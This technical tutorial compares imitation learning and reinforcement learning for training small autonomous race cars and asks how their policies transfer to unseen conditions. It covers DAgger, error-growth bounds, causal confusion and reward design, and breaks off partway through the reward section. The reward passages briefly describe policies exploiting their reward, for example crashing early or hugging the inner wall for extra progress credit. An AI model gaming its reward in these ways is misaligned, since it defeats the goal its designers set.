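# Imitation learning versus reinforcement learning for safety-critical control: how learned policies transfer to unseen conditions

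## What is being compared, and what counts as an unseen condition

Engineers have two main ways to train a neural network to steer a car or fly a drone. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy an expert. In reinforcement learning, it improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Both methods produce a function from sensor readings to control commands, and both can do well in the conditions they were trained in, but differences appear when those conditions change.

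Suppose a one-tenth-scale race car has to drive a track next week that was not part of its training, and there will be no time to retrain it there. The engineer has to choose a training method now. The right choice depends on what is new about the track, how close to the walls the trained car drives, and how serious a crash would be.

### The control loop and its vocabulary

In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues trained a car of this kind with both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, and their set-up is simple enough to illustrate the terms. The car has a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. From each scan, the controller takes nine distances, one straight ahead and the others at 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees to either side, and caps them at 10 m. A neural network with two hidden layers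 of 64 units each turns these distances into a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to a steering angle between −34 and 34 degrees. During training, the car drives at a constant 1 m/s.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the *state* as the minimal set of variables needed, along with the future commands, to predict what happens next. For the race car on a track of fixed shape, these are position, heading, speed and wheel angle. How much detail the state needs depends on the job. Gammelli and colleagues would let a designer leave out the tyres and suspension for a city car, but not for a high-performance racer.

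The *observation* is what the sensors report, here the nine distances. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, the scanner gives the same reading on two straight stretches of equal width. It also gives the same reading at one spot passed at 1 m/s and at 2 m/s, because a single scan does not measure speed. The current reading is then not enough to predict what comes next, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, suggests adding recent past readings to recover some of the missing information. The nine-distance controller does not use past readings.

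The *action* is the steering angle and, in many racing set-ups, also the speed. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), the task is to choose both from raw LiDAR data to get round the track as quickly as possible. The *policy*, written π, maps observations to actions. It can return a single action or a probability for each possible action.

When the policy's own actions decide what it receives next, it runs in closed loop. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). Gammelli and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product. With the observation standing in for the full state, and sensor noise left aside, it reads

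$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_t=h(s_t).$$

Here p₀ describes where the car starts, p how the car responds to an action, and h what the sensors report in a given state. The engineer chooses π. The environment determines the other three, and any of them can differ between training and use.

Last comes the *return*, the total reward along a trajectory. A reward is a number that the car earns at each step. Hamilton and colleagues set it to the distance gained along the middle of the track since the previous step, so one lap of their 57.5 m training track adds up to 57.5. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards:

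$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

With their γ of 0.99, a metre gained a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a metre gained at once.

### What each method needs

Imitation learning needs an expert and a record of what the expert did. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a scripted controller or another trained policy. Hamilton and colleagues used pure pursuit, a classical algorithm that picks a point some way ahead on a given path and steers towards it, and they gave it a path round the middle of the track. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, then adjusts the network's weights θ until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible on average:

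$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(a_j,\pi_\theta(o_j)\big),$$

where M is the number of recorded pairs and ℓ measures the gap between the two actions. Nobody has to write a reward, and the data can come from the real car. The weakness is that the record covers only the states the expert reached, so a policy that drifts off the expert's line has no examples to go by and its errors can grow. DAgger, an interactive variant, has the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches, round after round.

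Reinforcement learning needs a reward and an environment where the policy can fail safely. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), a car of this type starts with a network of random weights, drives, uses the collected experience to adjust the weights, and repeats until it gets round the track. Because nobody supplies the correct action, the policy has to try actions of unknown value. On hardware this would mean many crashes, so training normally happens in a simulator, and the policy inherits the simulator's errors. Someone also has to write the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit it in ways its designer never wanted. They would lean towards reinforcement learning where a good simulator makes experience easy and safe to collect, and towards demonstrations where showing the task is easier than scoring it.

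Four reinforcement-learning algorithms recur in the experiments:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that each action on a short fixed list would bring and takes the best one, so it cannot output a continuous steering angle.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a continuous action and a second to estimate that action's return, and it explores by adding random noise to the output.
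- SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs an action network with return estimates, but it pays the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which widens the experience it collects.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from driving that the current policy has just done, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Ways a condition can be new

*Zero-shot transfer* means using a trained policy in a new condition with no further training. Hamilton and colleagues study only this kind of transfer because updating a network while the car drives takes too much computation, and further training in the new condition is an option only if the policy is already safe there. They add that firms also deploy a trained model and release updates occasionally.

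The mildest unseen condition is a new start state on a known track, where only p₀ changes. A car that finishes a lap crosses the line at a slightly different position from the one it started in, so one good lap is weak evidence that it can drive a second. Hamilton and colleagues always started the car at the same spot, so they stopped training only when the policy had completed at least two laps in ten consecutive trials.

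*Model mismatch* means that the vehicle responds to an action differently than it did in training, so the term p changes. For example, a policy trained at 1 m/s has to steer at 0.5 or 1.5 m/s. The same mismatch happens by accident on a real car when the speed regulator is badly tuned or the wheels slip.

It is worth working out why speed should hurt at all. In the simplest model of a car, the wheels roll exactly where they point and the heading changes at the rate

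$$\dot\psi=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},$$

with v the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. Dividing by v gives the curvature of the path, tan δ / L, and the speed has dropped out. On this model a controller that reads only distances and sets only the steering angle would trace the same path at any speed. Real cars depart from it for at least two reasons. At 1.5 m/s the car covers half as much ground again between a scan and the wheels' response to it. The tyres must also supply 2.25 times the sideways acceleration in the same bend, since that grows with the square of speed, and at some point they slide. Neither effect shows in the nine distances until the car is already off its line.

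Simulators inherently introduce model mismatch. In *End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023), the simulated car follows a simplified bicycle model, which represents each axle with one wheel and only approximates the real car's dynamics.

*Domain mismatch* means that the policy's inputs differ from those in training, though the car may handle as before. Hamilton and colleagues create it by putting traffic cones on the training track and by moving the car to two other tracks, one with a junction where the car must choose between two paths and one with long straights and sharp turns. Sensor noise is also a domain mismatch. Cones are especially hard to detect with the nine-distance input because its beams near the front are 30 degrees apart. Two metres ahead of the car, the central beam and its neighbour are about 1.15 m apart, and a cone standing between them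 changes none of the nine distances.

One of these mismatches can lead to the other. A car that goes too fast runs wide, and its scanner then returns distances that never occurred in training. Speed can also degrade the inputs directly. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Massa and colleagues tested a full-size Roborace car and found that its estimate of its own position was off sideways by almost 1.5 m on average at 200 km/h, compared with 0.1 m at 60 km/h. The distinction is still useful because better modelling of the car addresses one mismatch, while more varied tracks and sensor data address the other.

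*Sim-to-real transfer*, the use on hardware of a policy trained in simulation, changes many conditions at once. Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Racing*, list sensor noise, tyre-road contact and changes in the surroundings among the things that simulators simplify to save computation, and note that racing speeds amplify the resulting errors. A crash on hardware is not enough to identify its cause, because a shiny wall that scatters the laser and a dusty floor that reduces the tyres' grip can make the car crash at the same corner. Hamilton and colleagues therefore changed the speed, the obstacles and the track separately in simulation before they moved to the real car.

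### Inside and outside the training distribution

Whether a condition is unseen depends on what the policy was trained on. Hamilton and colleagues trained one imitation policy on a single track and another on three, so the track with the sharp turns was unseen only for the first policy.

An unseen condition can also come from either inside or outside the training distribution. Suppose a simulator trains a policy on random tracks at random speeds between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. A newly generated track at 1.1 m/s is unseen because the policy has never driven it, but it comes from the training distribution. Testing on enough new tracks and speeds from that distribution gives a reliable estimate of how often the policy crashes under such conditions. The same track at 1.5 m/s is outside the distribution, and no number of tests between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s can establish the crash rate there. If a policy is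 trained on one track, at one speed and from one start position, almost any change falls outside its training distribution.

An *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the race car, it might be an indoor track with a dry flat floor, walls high enough for the laser to hit, a lane at least 2 m wide, nothing on the track, and speeds up to 1 m/s. The designer chooses this domain, so it may differ from the training distribution, which is determined by the data. Where the domain extends beyond the training data, someone has to show by test or argument that the policy transfers. The designer makes no promise about the policy outside the domain, and needs a way to detect when the car has left it.

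The *safety margin* is the error in position or timing that a trajectory can absorb before a collision. The track maps that Charles and colleagues show for small race cars have a fixed width of 2.20 m. A car 0.3 m wide in the middle of such a track has 0.95 m on each side. If it drives along a straight at 1 m/s with its heading off by 10 degrees, it approaches the wall at 0.17 m/s and has about 5.5 seconds to correct the error. A car that runs 0.1 m from the wall to save distance has about 0.6 seconds, or about 0.4 at 1.5 m/s. So the same mismatch can be harmless for one policy and cause a crash for another that takes a faster line. Sensing delay also uses up this margin. Betz and colleagues summarise a drone study in which Falanga and colleagues related the longest delay a vehicle can safely tolerate to its speed, agility and sensor range.

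### Why researchers race small cars

Racing tests a controller in ways that ordinary driving rarely does, because the car runs near the limit of its grip, the controller must decide quickly, and the fast line passes close to the walls. Lap time measures performance unambiguously. A crash in a closed room harms nobody, so researchers can study manoeuvres that, as Hamilton and colleagues point out, would be too dangerous to try on public roads.

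The usual vehicle is the F1TENTH car, also written F1/10 and now called RoboRacer. Charles and colleagues describe it as having the chassis of a commercial radio-controlled car, a single-plane LiDAR, cameras, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and a small on-board computer. The car has an open design, costs a moderate amount, and comes with simulators and track maps. Full-size alternatives such as the Indy Autonomous Challenge are expensive and use proprietary hardware. The simulators differ considerably, so training "in simulation" can mean different things in different papers. The basic F1TENTH Gym is two-dimensional and simulates LiDAR but no camera, while others render photorealistic 3D scenes.

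A racetrack is also a much simpler environment than a street. Betz and colleagues describe it as a single lane between an inner and an outer boundary, often with a run-off area of grass, gravel or tarmac before the wall. It has no oncoming traffic, pedestrians or traffic lights, and most of the research they survey involves only one car on the track. However, a car can find it harder to work out its position on a track, because a wide circuit with distant walls has few landmarks.

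The surveys differ on how much carries over from racing to road cars. Charles and colleagues write that techniques for collision avoidance, sensor fusion and control under uncertainty translate directly to everyday roads. Betz and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that the requirements differ too much to transfer a complete racing system, so methods have to be transferred individually. Their view seems right for learned policies, because a racing reward based on speed pushes a policy towards the wall, whereas a road-car designer would reward distance from the kerb. Crash rates on a racetrack are therefore a poor guide to crash rates on a road, though the mechanism behind a crash, such as a steering policy with no information about the car's speed, can be the same in both places.

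## Training by imitation and how its errors grow

To train the race car by imitation, an engineer chooses an expert, records it driving, fits a network to the recording, lets the network drive, and corrects what goes wrong. The steps through fitting the network are ordinary supervised learning. The difficulty starts when the network drives, because each mistake changes the sensor readings it gets next.

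### From an expert to a policy that drives

The choice of expert limits what the learner can achieve, since all the guarantees below compare the learner with the expert. A learner that perfectly copies a driver who clips the walls will clip them too. A scripted expert such as pure pursuit drives consistently, but it may use information that the learner lacks. The pure-pursuit expert of Hamilton and colleagues steers using the car's position relative to a known path, while their network receives nine distances. If two positions produce the same nine distances but need different steering, no network with those inputs can copy the expert at both.

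Recording an expert quickly produces many similar examples. If the controller makes 20 decisions a second (an assumed figure), one lap of the 57.5 m track at 1 m/s yields 1,150 pairs of reading and action. Ten laps yield 11,500, but the extra pairs add little because the expert drives nearly the same line each time.

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the gap ℓ in the behaviour cloning loss is usually the squared error, ‖π_θ(o_j) − a_j‖². It pulls the network towards the average of the recorded actions, which can be an action that no expert would take. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a cone by steering 20 degrees left and half by steering 20 degrees right. The average is zero degrees, straight into the cone. A network that outputs a probability for each action can keep the two options apart. Its training then minimises the log loss,

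$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid o_j)},$$

which is small when the network gives a high probability to what the expert did. Either loss can be low on held-out recordings while the car still fails its laps.

### From one wrong action to a lost lap

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much such mistakes can cost. Take a run of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for a step spent crashed. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy and π* for the expert. Let ε be the chance that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and ε_k the same chance at step k alone. The bound for cloning goes back to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell, and a short argument leads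 to it:

1. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it. The error rates from the expert's states therefore apply, and the chance that the first disagreement comes at step k is at most ε_k.
2. After that disagreement, the car may reach states that the record does not contain, and nothing limits the error there. In the worst case, step k and every later step cost 1 where the expert's would have cost 0, a loss of T − k + 1.
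3. Multiply the chance by the loss and add up over all steps:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}(T-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k\;\le\;T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\varepsilon_k\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, a tenth of the run. A policy reaches it only if all its mistakes come at the first step. If the error rate is constant, the middle sum gives 5.05. That is an average over uneven runs. About 90% of them contain no disagreement, and in this worst case the rest lose about half their length.

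Errors do grow with T² on some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, so an early error affects later predictions. The formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes for these values of ε and T.

Now suppose that the learner has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself. Suppose also that one wrong action costs at most u extra if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Call u the recovery constant. Ross and colleagues compare a series of mixed drives, where in drive t the learner steers for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Drive 0 is then all expert and drive T all learner. Drives t − 1 and t differ only in who acts at step t, and the expert finishes both. If learner and expert would choose the same action there, the two drives cost the same, and otherwise they differ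 by at most u. Adding up the differences gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]\;\le\;u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;uT\varepsilon ,$$

with π_{1:t} for drive t and each ε_t taken on the learner's own states. For the same numbers and u = 1, the bound is 0.1, against 10 for cloning.

A recovery constant of u = 1 is optimistic for a vehicle, because it holds if the cost only counts disagreements with the expert. If the expert needs 20 steps to bring the car back to its line, u can be 20, which makes the bound 2. If the wrong action puts the car into the wall, u is the number of steps left in the run, and the bound is again on the order of T²ε. So u depends on the safety margin, and it is larger on a tight racing line than in mid-lane.

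Both bounds can be far from what happens on a track. For the 1,150-step lap with ε = 0.001, T²ε is about 1,320, which exceeds the maximum possible cost of 1,150, so the bound gives no information. On a wide track, the network may still drive well when the car is slightly off its line, and then the worst case in step 2 does not occur.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also assumes that ε is the same in both bounds, which is unlikely. A small network might match the expert with an error of 0.001 along one smooth line but 0.01 over the wider range of states that the learner visits, which would raise the second bound to 1.

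### DAgger

The better bound needs a low error on the learner's own states, and nobody knows those states until the learner exists. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets round this by alternating between driving and training:

1. The expert drives, and the engineer stores its states and actions in a dataset D.
2. The engineer trains a policy on all of D.
3. That policy drives for one or more runs. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
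4. The expert names the action it would have taken in every state of these runs, and the engineer adds those pairs to D.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer tests all the policies in closed loop and keeps the best.

The option in step 3 exists because early policies make many mistakes and can fill the dataset with states that a better policy never reaches. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, with β = 0 after the first round, often performs best.

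Their theorem guarantees that at least one of the N policies has a cost at most about uTε_N above the expert's, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. The number of rounds must grow with uT, and the loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem is only a guide there. The closed-loop test in step 5 matters because the theorem doesn't guarantee that every policy in the series is good.

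In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart at fixed speed in the video game Super Tux Kart, using a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen as input and a human with a joystick as the expert. The track floats in space, so they measured performance by falls per lap. The cloned controller did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. The DAgger controller, trained with about 1,000 new data points a round, almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

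A similar test used the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning algorithm as the expert. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never included standing right next to one.

### Asking less of the expert

DAgger is convenient when the expert is a program that can label any state in a millisecond. It is awkward when the expert is a person, who has to move a joystick that doesn't control the car and can't see whether the correction would have worked. The early policies also drive the car and can crash it. Several variants change who drives during data collection.

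| Method | Who steers during recording | What enters the dataset | What the expert must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | The expert's states and actions | Drive well |
| DAgger | Mostly the learner | The expert's action for every state the learner reaches | Name the right action without feeling its effect |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | The learner, until the expert takes over | The expert's actions during takeovers | Watch all the time, judge danger, and drive back to safety |
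| Expert intervention learning | The learner, until the expert takes over | The takeovers and their timing | The same, with a consistent threshold for stepping in |
| Noise injection, including DART | The expert, with random disturbances on its commands | The commands that the expert intended | Keep correcting the disturbances |

HG-DAgger lets a human expert take over the car and control it naturally, but it records no data while the expert lets the learner drive. Expert intervention learning also uses the periods without intervention. It treats the learner's actions during those periods as good enough, and its actions just before a takeover as bad. Both methods rely on the expert taking over in time, so they suit tasks with wide safety margins or low speeds.

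Noise injection collects recovery data without letting a partly trained policy drive. The disturbances push the car off the expert's path, and the dataset records how the expert steers back. DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, adjusts the noise over several rounds to resemble the learner's errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in theory, this adjustment is unnecessary if the expert itself recovers reliably from small disturbances. In that case, it is enough to add noise of one fixed size, equal in all directions, to some of the expert's runs.

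In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of HalfCheetah, a running robot, sufficiently large noise did about as well as the iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise, which they attribute to poor runs by the early learners and to DART's aggressive shaping of the noise. On a real car, the noise reduces the safety margin, which is acceptable when the expert drives in mid-lane but may not be when the expert drives a racing line.

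### When cloning alone is enough

The T²ε bound led many researchers to believe that cloning is inherently inferior to DAgger on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that whether cloning is inferior depends on how one counts errors. In the argument for cloning above, one factor of T arises because a mistake can spoil the rest of the run. The other comes from adding up per-step errors to get the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run.

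Foster and colleagues bound that per-run chance directly. With n expert runs, a set Π of policies to choose from, and a total reward per run of at most R, a policy trained with log loss falls short of a deterministic expert by at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here J is a reward, so higher is better. The length of the run does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows with T, as it does for DAgger, instead of with T². The proof uses the same fact as step 1 above. The expert's run and the learner's run are identical up to their first disagreement, so the chance that a run contains one is the same whichever of them drives.

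As a rough example that ignores constants, suppose log|Π| is 10 and the engineer has 1,000 expert runs of T = 100 steps. Under the older analysis, the per-step error is about 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the total error over a run is T² × 0.01 = 100, equivalent to an error at every step. Under the newer analysis, the total error is T × 0.01 = 1.

The guarantee requires Π to contain the expert, a condition that fails whenever the expert uses information that the network lacks. It also requires the policy to use the same weights at every step, as almost all driving networks do. The expert should be deterministic, because with a randomised expert the number of runs needed can again grow with T².

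Foster and colleagues also prove that under the first two conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat log-loss cloning on every problem. They still expect interaction to help in some cases, such as when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to correct. Cloning then has to learn the hard behaviour, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They cloned a simulated two-legged walker over runs of 50 to 500 steps and found that performance didn't depend on run length. The clone used the same network design as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. In a toy driving task, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance was slightly worse on longer runs. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as runs get longer.

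### Continuous actions

Steering angles are continuous, so a network trained on recorded angles will output 11.98 degrees where the expert chose 12. If any difference counts as a disagreement, the network disagrees with the expert at every step, ε is 1, and neither the T²ε bound nor that of Foster and colleagues is informative. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this happens even for very simple functions. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the true value and still almost never match it exactly.

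With continuous actions, the outcome depends on what the vehicle does with small errors. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict definition of stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is stable if, for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert .$$

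Any difference in starting point or action then fades geometrically. With ρ = 0.9, its effect falls to about a tenth after 22 steps.

Cloning can be unsafe even in such a system. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are stable both by themselves and under the expert's control, with smooth dynamics and a smooth expert. In these systems, any smooth policy without memory or elaborate randomness, learned only from the expert's data, can still have a driving error that grows like 1.05^T times its training error, up to a ceiling. A training error of 0.001 becomes about 0.13 after 100 steps and passes 1 after about 140. The figure 1.05 is specific to their construction, and a real car has its own rate. For some systems that are not stable without the expert, they prove that the error grows like 2^T for any algorithm and any policy. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in ten steps.

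A one-dimensional version shows how this comes about. Let x be the distance from the expert's line, with

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,\qquad \rho>1,\quad \xi=+1\ \text{or}\ -1 .$$

The expert knows ξ and cancels the error. Once on the line it stays there, so its data contain only x = 0 and can't be used to determine ξ. A smooth learner responds to small errors roughly as u = kx. Each step then multiplies the error by k + ρ if ξ is +1, or by k − ρ if ξ is −1. For any k, one of these factors is at least ρ in size, so the error grows for one of the two values of ξ. The full proof uses the same argument in more dimensions, with systems that are stable without control.

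A rough equivalent on a track is an expert that always drives in the middle of the lane. Its recorded driving doesn't show how hard to steer back from half a metre off centre, which depends on speed and delay. Steering back too hard makes the car weave more and more widely.

These results are compatible with the experiments on the walker, which also has continuous actions, because Simchowitz and colleagues show that bad cases exist among harmless-looking systems but do not claim that most systems are bad. They also prove that if the learned policy and the vehicle together are stable in the above sense, the driving error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the run. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and a policy whose output changes no faster than its input, the multiple is 30.

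A learner with only recordings cannot check this stability because it has no model of how the vehicle responds. An engineer with a simulator or a test track can check it by pushing the car off its line and watching whether it comes back. Rounding the steering to, for example, 69 one-degree settings makes the actions discrete but does not solve the problem, because the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

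### Remedies that need no further expert time

Injecting noise is one way to limit this error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to T if the expert's states are spread out enough around its path, and noise produces that spread. In the one-dimensional example, a single recording with x away from zero is enough to determine the sign ξ.

Action chunking changes the policy instead of the data. The network outputs a sequence of actions, and the vehicle carries them all out before consulting its sensors again. This is less safe for some vehicles, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it prevents exponential growth of errors if the system is stable without feedback. Within a chunk, the learner cannot react wrongly to its own errors, so they fade. The chunk has to be long enough for them to do so. With C = 3 and ρ = 0.9, an error can triple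 before it shrinks, and the definition guarantees a reduction only from the eleventh step on. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that chunking avoided the exponential growth seen with plain cloning in simulations of a system they constructed.

A car steered directly does not meet the condition. If its heading is off by 10 degrees and the wheels stay straight, it moves further from its line with every metre. At 20 decisions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds. In that time, a car heading 10 degrees towards a wall at 1.5 m/s would hit it from 0.1 m away.

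Zhang and colleagues point out that in robot arms, a fast low-level controller that tracks target positions makes the combined system stable. The same idea should work for vehicles. The network would output a few waypoints at a time, and a conventional controller would steer along them, using fresh measurements to correct the steering between plans.

### What the guarantees leave out

Every bound in this section compares learner and expert in one environment, where the start states, the vehicle's response and the sensor readings have the same distributions in training and in use. On a new track, ε may be different, and nobody has measured it there. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the DAgger bound for 100 steps and u = 1 rises from 0.1 to 5. At a new speed, a previously stable loop of policy and vehicle may become unstable.

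DAgger collects examples of recovery, and learning to steer away from a nearby wall may help a car in any corridor. But the theory does not guarantee this, and the kart experiment cannot test it because Ross and colleagues trained and tested on a single track. Their Mario experiment used new, randomly generated levels of the same difficulty, so it tested transfer only within the training distribution.

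A policy can also fit the expert's data by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. This is called causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings but useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the policy brakes.

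The race car has a similar problem. Adding recent readings and actions to the network's input makes up for the missing speed measurement, but it also gives the network the previous steering command. If the expert holds its steering steady in 95 of 100 steps, repeating the last command is right 95% of the time. In closed loop, a car following this rule starts with straight wheels and never turns. More laps from the same expert do not help, because the rule is equally accurate on all of them. DAgger helps because the expert keeps labelling "turn" in states where the last command was "straight", so the rule stops fitting the data.

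That failure shows up on the first lap, but others appear only on a new track. If all the bends in training go left, a network can do well with a general bias to the left, and neither DAgger nor noise on that track would reveal the bias. Foster and colleagues include causal confusion among the instabilities that probably occur in practice but current theory is too coarse to explain.

### Where small errors are costly

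The recovery constant u is a single worst case for the whole run, and the cloning loss gives every recorded moment the same weight. In reality, a steering error of two degrees may mean nothing on a long straight and a crash at the entry to a bend. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a way to score each state by how much a small error there can hurt. They define the criticality of a state s as

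$$C_\epsilon(s)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta_\epsilon}\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)+\delta\big)-\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big),$$

where π_E(s) is the expert's action, δ a disturbance within a small budget Δ_ε, and Q̄ an estimate of how likely the run is to end in failure after that action. A score near zero means that no small error at that point changes the outcome much.

Q̄ is estimated by freezing an imitation policy and training an adversary against it with the SAC algorithm. The adversary adds a small disturbance to each action and gets a higher reward when the task fails. This is easier than training a policy to correct mistakes, because there are more ways to make a task fail than to recover it. Criticality differs from u because the disturbance has to be small and the adversary stays active for the rest of the run, whereas u assumes that the expert takes over.

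Ciftci and colleagues tested their score for how critical each state is on robot arms. When an arm picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the gripper closes, as it lines up with the handle. Simpler measures, such as distance to the object or size of the action, peak at other times. The group reports that giving critical states more weight in the cloning loss raised success rates, and that small sets of highly critical demonstrations could replace much larger ones.

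The method could carry over to cars, but the scores may not. It needs a simulator or safe hardware in which the policy can fail many times. On a track, it may well select the moment of turning into a sharp bend rather than the moment when the car is closest to the wall. An engineer could then concentrate the expert's labels there. The scores would need recomputing for each speed, since a car that can recover from a two-degree error in a bend at 1 m/s may not recover at 1.5 m/s.

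## Training by reinforcement and what it leaves uncovered

An imitation policy is unreliable in situations that its expert demonstrations don't cover. A reinforcement learning policy learns from the consequences of its own driving, including crashes, instead of from demonstrations. What it learns depends on the simulator and the reward.

### The training loop

To train the small race car this way, an engineer goes through these steps:

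1. Choose a simulator and decide what changes from run to run, such as the start position, the track or the tyre grip.
2. Write a reward and the conditions that end a run, such as a crash, a finished lap or a time limit.
3. Let the policy drive with some randomness in its actions, and store each observation, action, reward and next observation.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions that lead to a higher return.
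5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy meets a stopping rule, then switch the randomness off and test in closed loop.

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a steering action may cause a crash two seconds later. DDPG and SAC deal with this through their second network, Q, which estimates the return that follows an action. For one stored step, Q trains towards the target

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(o_{t+1},\pi(o_{t+1})\big),$$

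or towards r_t alone if the run ended there. (SAC also counts its bonus for varied actions.) After a crash, Q falls for the last action, then for the one before it, and so on back as the updates repeat. The policy can thus learn to avoid a bad entry to a bend, even though the car touches the wall only at the exit.

Studies differ in when they stop training. Hamilton and colleagues stopped once the car completed its laps reliably, whereas Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, trained every policy for 100,000 steps, by which point all had converged. The choice probably affects safety, because a policy that has only just learned to complete a lap may still drive slowly, with a margin for error that further training for speed can use up.

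### Two rewards and the driving they produce

The goal in racing is a short lap time, but a reward paid once per lap gives little information about which of a thousand actions helped. Most racing work therefore uses a progress reward like that of Hamilton and colleagues:

$$r_t=s_t-s_{t-1},$$

where s_t is the distance travelled along the centre line by step t. Bári et al. (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, derive this from how human drivers judge a corner, by watching whether their time difference to a reference lap grows or shrinks. If the reference lap runs along the centre line at constant speed v_ref, the time gained on it in one step of length Δt is

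$$\frac{s_t-s_{t-1}}{v_{\text{ref}}}-\Delta t .$$

Dropping the constant Δt and the scale leaves the progress reward.

Summed over a lap, the full expression gives the reference lap time minus the car's own. Without the constant, the sum is the length of the track, whether the lap takes 40 seconds or 60, so driving faster raises the return only because of the discount γ or a time limit. With γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, driving endlessly at 1 m/s gives a discounted return of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 m, and at 1.5 m/s it gives 7.5 m. With the constant, however, a new policy that is slower than the reference loses reward at every step, so it can raise its return by crashing early.

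Rewarding progress along the centre line also draws the policy towards the inner wall of a bend, even at constant speed. In a lane 2.2 m wide whose inner wall has a radius of 1 m, the centre line has a radius of 2.1 m. The centre of a car 0.3 m wide that passes 5 cm from the inner wall follows a radius of 1.2 m, so each metre it drives there earns 1.75 m of progress.

To discourage this, designers add terms. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) adds a bonus for finishing a lap, penalties for leaving the track, damage or slow progress, and a penalty for commands beyond the permitted range. Evans and colleagues tested a reward with crash and offset terms:

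$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{after a crash}\\ +1 & \text{after a completed lap}\\ 0.04\,V_t\cos\theta_t-0.004\,d_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

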